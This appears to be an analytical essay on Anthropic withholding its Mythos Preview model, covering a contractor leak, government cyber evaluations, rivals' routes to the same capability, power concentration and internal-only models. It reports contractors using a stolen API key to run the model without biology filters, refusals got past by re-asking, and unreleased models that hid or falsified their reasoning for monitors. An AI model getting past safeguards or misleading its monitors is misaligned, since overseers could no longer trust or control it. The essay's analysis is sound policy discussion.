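On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private Discord chat got access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details about Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data. The group reportedly used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

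Anthropic's August risk report seems to describe the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken the model's parameters or reached customer data.

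With software sending one request a second, the contractors could have collected about 1.2 million exchanges in two weeks, as many examples as OpenThoughts published. Neither account suggests that they did this. Anthropic also says it has seen no attempts by Chinese developers to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it needed a tip to discover the contractors.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. If 3,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of letting in someone who shouldn't be there, the chance of at least one leak is

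$$1-0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence except how easily the Discord group got in. A leaked account is less serious than a leaked model, because Anthropic can close the account.

### How long the lead lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The table adds the institute's later results, including those from a joint UK-US test.

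| Model | Access | Completed attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | General sale | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, April | General sale | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Selected partners | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| Kimi K3, July | Open weights | 1 of 10 | 17 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first result within the same month. That was too soon for OpenAI to have built it by copying Mythos, so the two companies had evidently reached a similar level independently. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that the newer version of Mythos Preview was still ahead, completing the attack twice as often as GPT-5.5 and becoming the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. But sceptics could point to Epoch AI's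 *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of other tests.

Open models took longer. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 completed one attack just over three months after Mythos Preview was announced, which makes it look closer to Mythos than it was. Its average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was released five months before Kimi K3.

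If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute warned that its measurements could not predict this, since the improvement in April had been unusually large. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model once it is released, though the institute got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again a few times. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already very useful for hacking. That is true of many tasks, but in July a defender with Mythos still had a considerable advantage over an attacker with Kimi K3.

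By December, the most capable models were well ahead of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

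Glasswing thus gave its partners a lead of a few weeks over OpenAI's customers and at least a few months over users of open models. It delayed the capability's spread only briefly, but that may have been enough for its stated purpose. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox within about two weeks of the announcement.

### What selling less cannot stop

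A rival usually has several ways to reach a capability, and the quickest one determines when it gets there:

$$T = \min(T_{\text{copying}},\ T_{\text{own research}},\ T_{\text{published methods}},\ T_{\text{hiring}},\ T_{\text{theft}})$$

The only direct effect of restricting sales is to make copying take longer. Suppose a developer needs four months to copy a skill and twelve to develop it independently, and has no other way to get it. If the seller makes copying impossible, the developer is delayed by eight months. A developer that needs only one month to develop the skill independently isn't delayed at all. In practice, a company can also copy part of a skill and work out the rest. But the formula helps to explain why withholding Mythos could slow Zhipu down without affecting OpenAI.

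Rivals were able to reproduce most of AlphaFold 3 from its published methods. A company can also keep its methods secret, as Isomorphic Labs now does, but that decision is separate from how it sells the model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it also published an extensive description of how the model finds, reproduces and patches vulnerabilities. The description helped defenders and presumably gave other developers some idea of what to train for.

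Employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if they never copy a file. They may know which experiments failed, and a rival can't learn that from finished results. Big Technology mentions distillation and top researchers returning to China when it introduces a discussion of how Chinese companies caught up. Nobody seems to have measured how much either contributed.

A withheld model can still be stolen from wherever it runs, and a rival who obtained its parameters would have the model itself. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, though AI companies guard their models better than most companies guard their data. Keeping a model internal may make it easier to guard because it could run in fewer places.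 Mythos Preview, for example, was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API.

A company can also reveal that something is possible. Every competitor learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview that a language model could carry out a long attack on its own, and that improving its general programming skills had been enough to make it capable of this. A company could avoid revealing this only by keeping the model's existence secret, which is difficult if it wants to recruit partners or sell impressive results. Competitors learned something similar about mathematics from the Riemann proof, although nobody outside Anthropic could use the model that produced it.

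### Power in the seller's hands

Withholding a model leaves its owner to decide who benefits from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in a July interview quoted by Big Technology, saying, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." OpenAI has a business interest in this view because it earns a lot of money from selling access, but that doesn't make the concern invalid.

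Shevlane anticipated this criticism of structured access and answered that the developer need not make the decisions alone. Governments could set rules for who gets which abilities, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who gets access. Shevlane also questioned whether handing out a technology distributes power. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it but gets no say in how others use it. And some technologies mostly help people who already have power, as handcuffs would still mostly help the police if everyone could buy them.

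This is a reasonable defence of an API with outside rules, but it is less convincing for a company that sells only services. Such a company would be the only user of its model and could compete with all other businesses in their own trades. A regulator could require it to accept customers on equal terms, but would find it harder to tell whether the company kept the best results for itself.

A government did intervene in the case of Mythos, though not in the way Shevlane proposed. Anthropic's announcements show that export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and that a set of American organizations regained access after the US government approved it. This shifted some power from the company to one country's government, leaving foreign hospitals and software developers with even less influence over decisions about access than they have as Anthropic's customers.

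### Less outside testing

A withheld model gets much less scrutiny than one on sale, because thousands of strangers look for faults in a model they can use. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it had no plans to release. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Less testing makes sense if the tests exist to protect customers, but it makes less sense if the danger comes from what a model does inside the company.

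As another form of review, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to check the risk report for omissions. The model's review took 24 minutes. It criticized one section as too reassuring and objected to the complete removal of an incident it judged important. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticisms, but a company's own model is no substitute for an outside auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to demand an outside audit of the report but had not done so.

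Safeguards can also hinder testing of models that are on sale. In comments on the essay *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026, one safety researcher complained that filters on hacking had become a huge problem for work on controlling AI systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, another evaluator, did get GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a pre-release test, so companies can evidently provide this kind of access when they choose to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for it.

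The essay's main concern is a growing gap between what insiders and outsiders can use. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, a delay that matters more as progress speeds up. In one forecast it cites, AI multiplies the speed of software research in June 2028 by 2.8 inside the leading company and by about 2 for outsiders whose model is three months older. By February 2029, the multipliers are 84 and 9. The forecast is speculative and, in the essay's view, overstates the gap, because outsiders will often work on problems where AI helps less than with software.

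In late June, the essay gave roughly a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic has since put two more generations of Fable on general sale, so the gap has not yet opened in that way. One commenter on the essay doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Another replied that they might keep the largest models to themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from them. Customers would still see steady improvement and might not notice how far behind they were.

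### The debate over internal-only models

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their best models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that some of these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

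Some of those involved want to keep such models inside the companies and let everyone else benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This is the argument for selling services, made for safety rather than to increase profit or prevent copying. It would keep criminals from using the models directly and give rivals less to distil. It would also let the companies move computing power from serving customers to their own research, which could make the internal models improve even faster.

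Some employees fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety and release the models anyway. But if the services argument is right, a company could also make more money by withholding a model, so outsiders can't treat an unreleased model as proof of caution. They would need to know what the company uses it for, how closely it monitors that work and who else may inspect it.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, but that withholding a model is not enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The record so far supports this. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Some insiders therefore want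 the companies to stop training new models, because a model can do damage before it is released.
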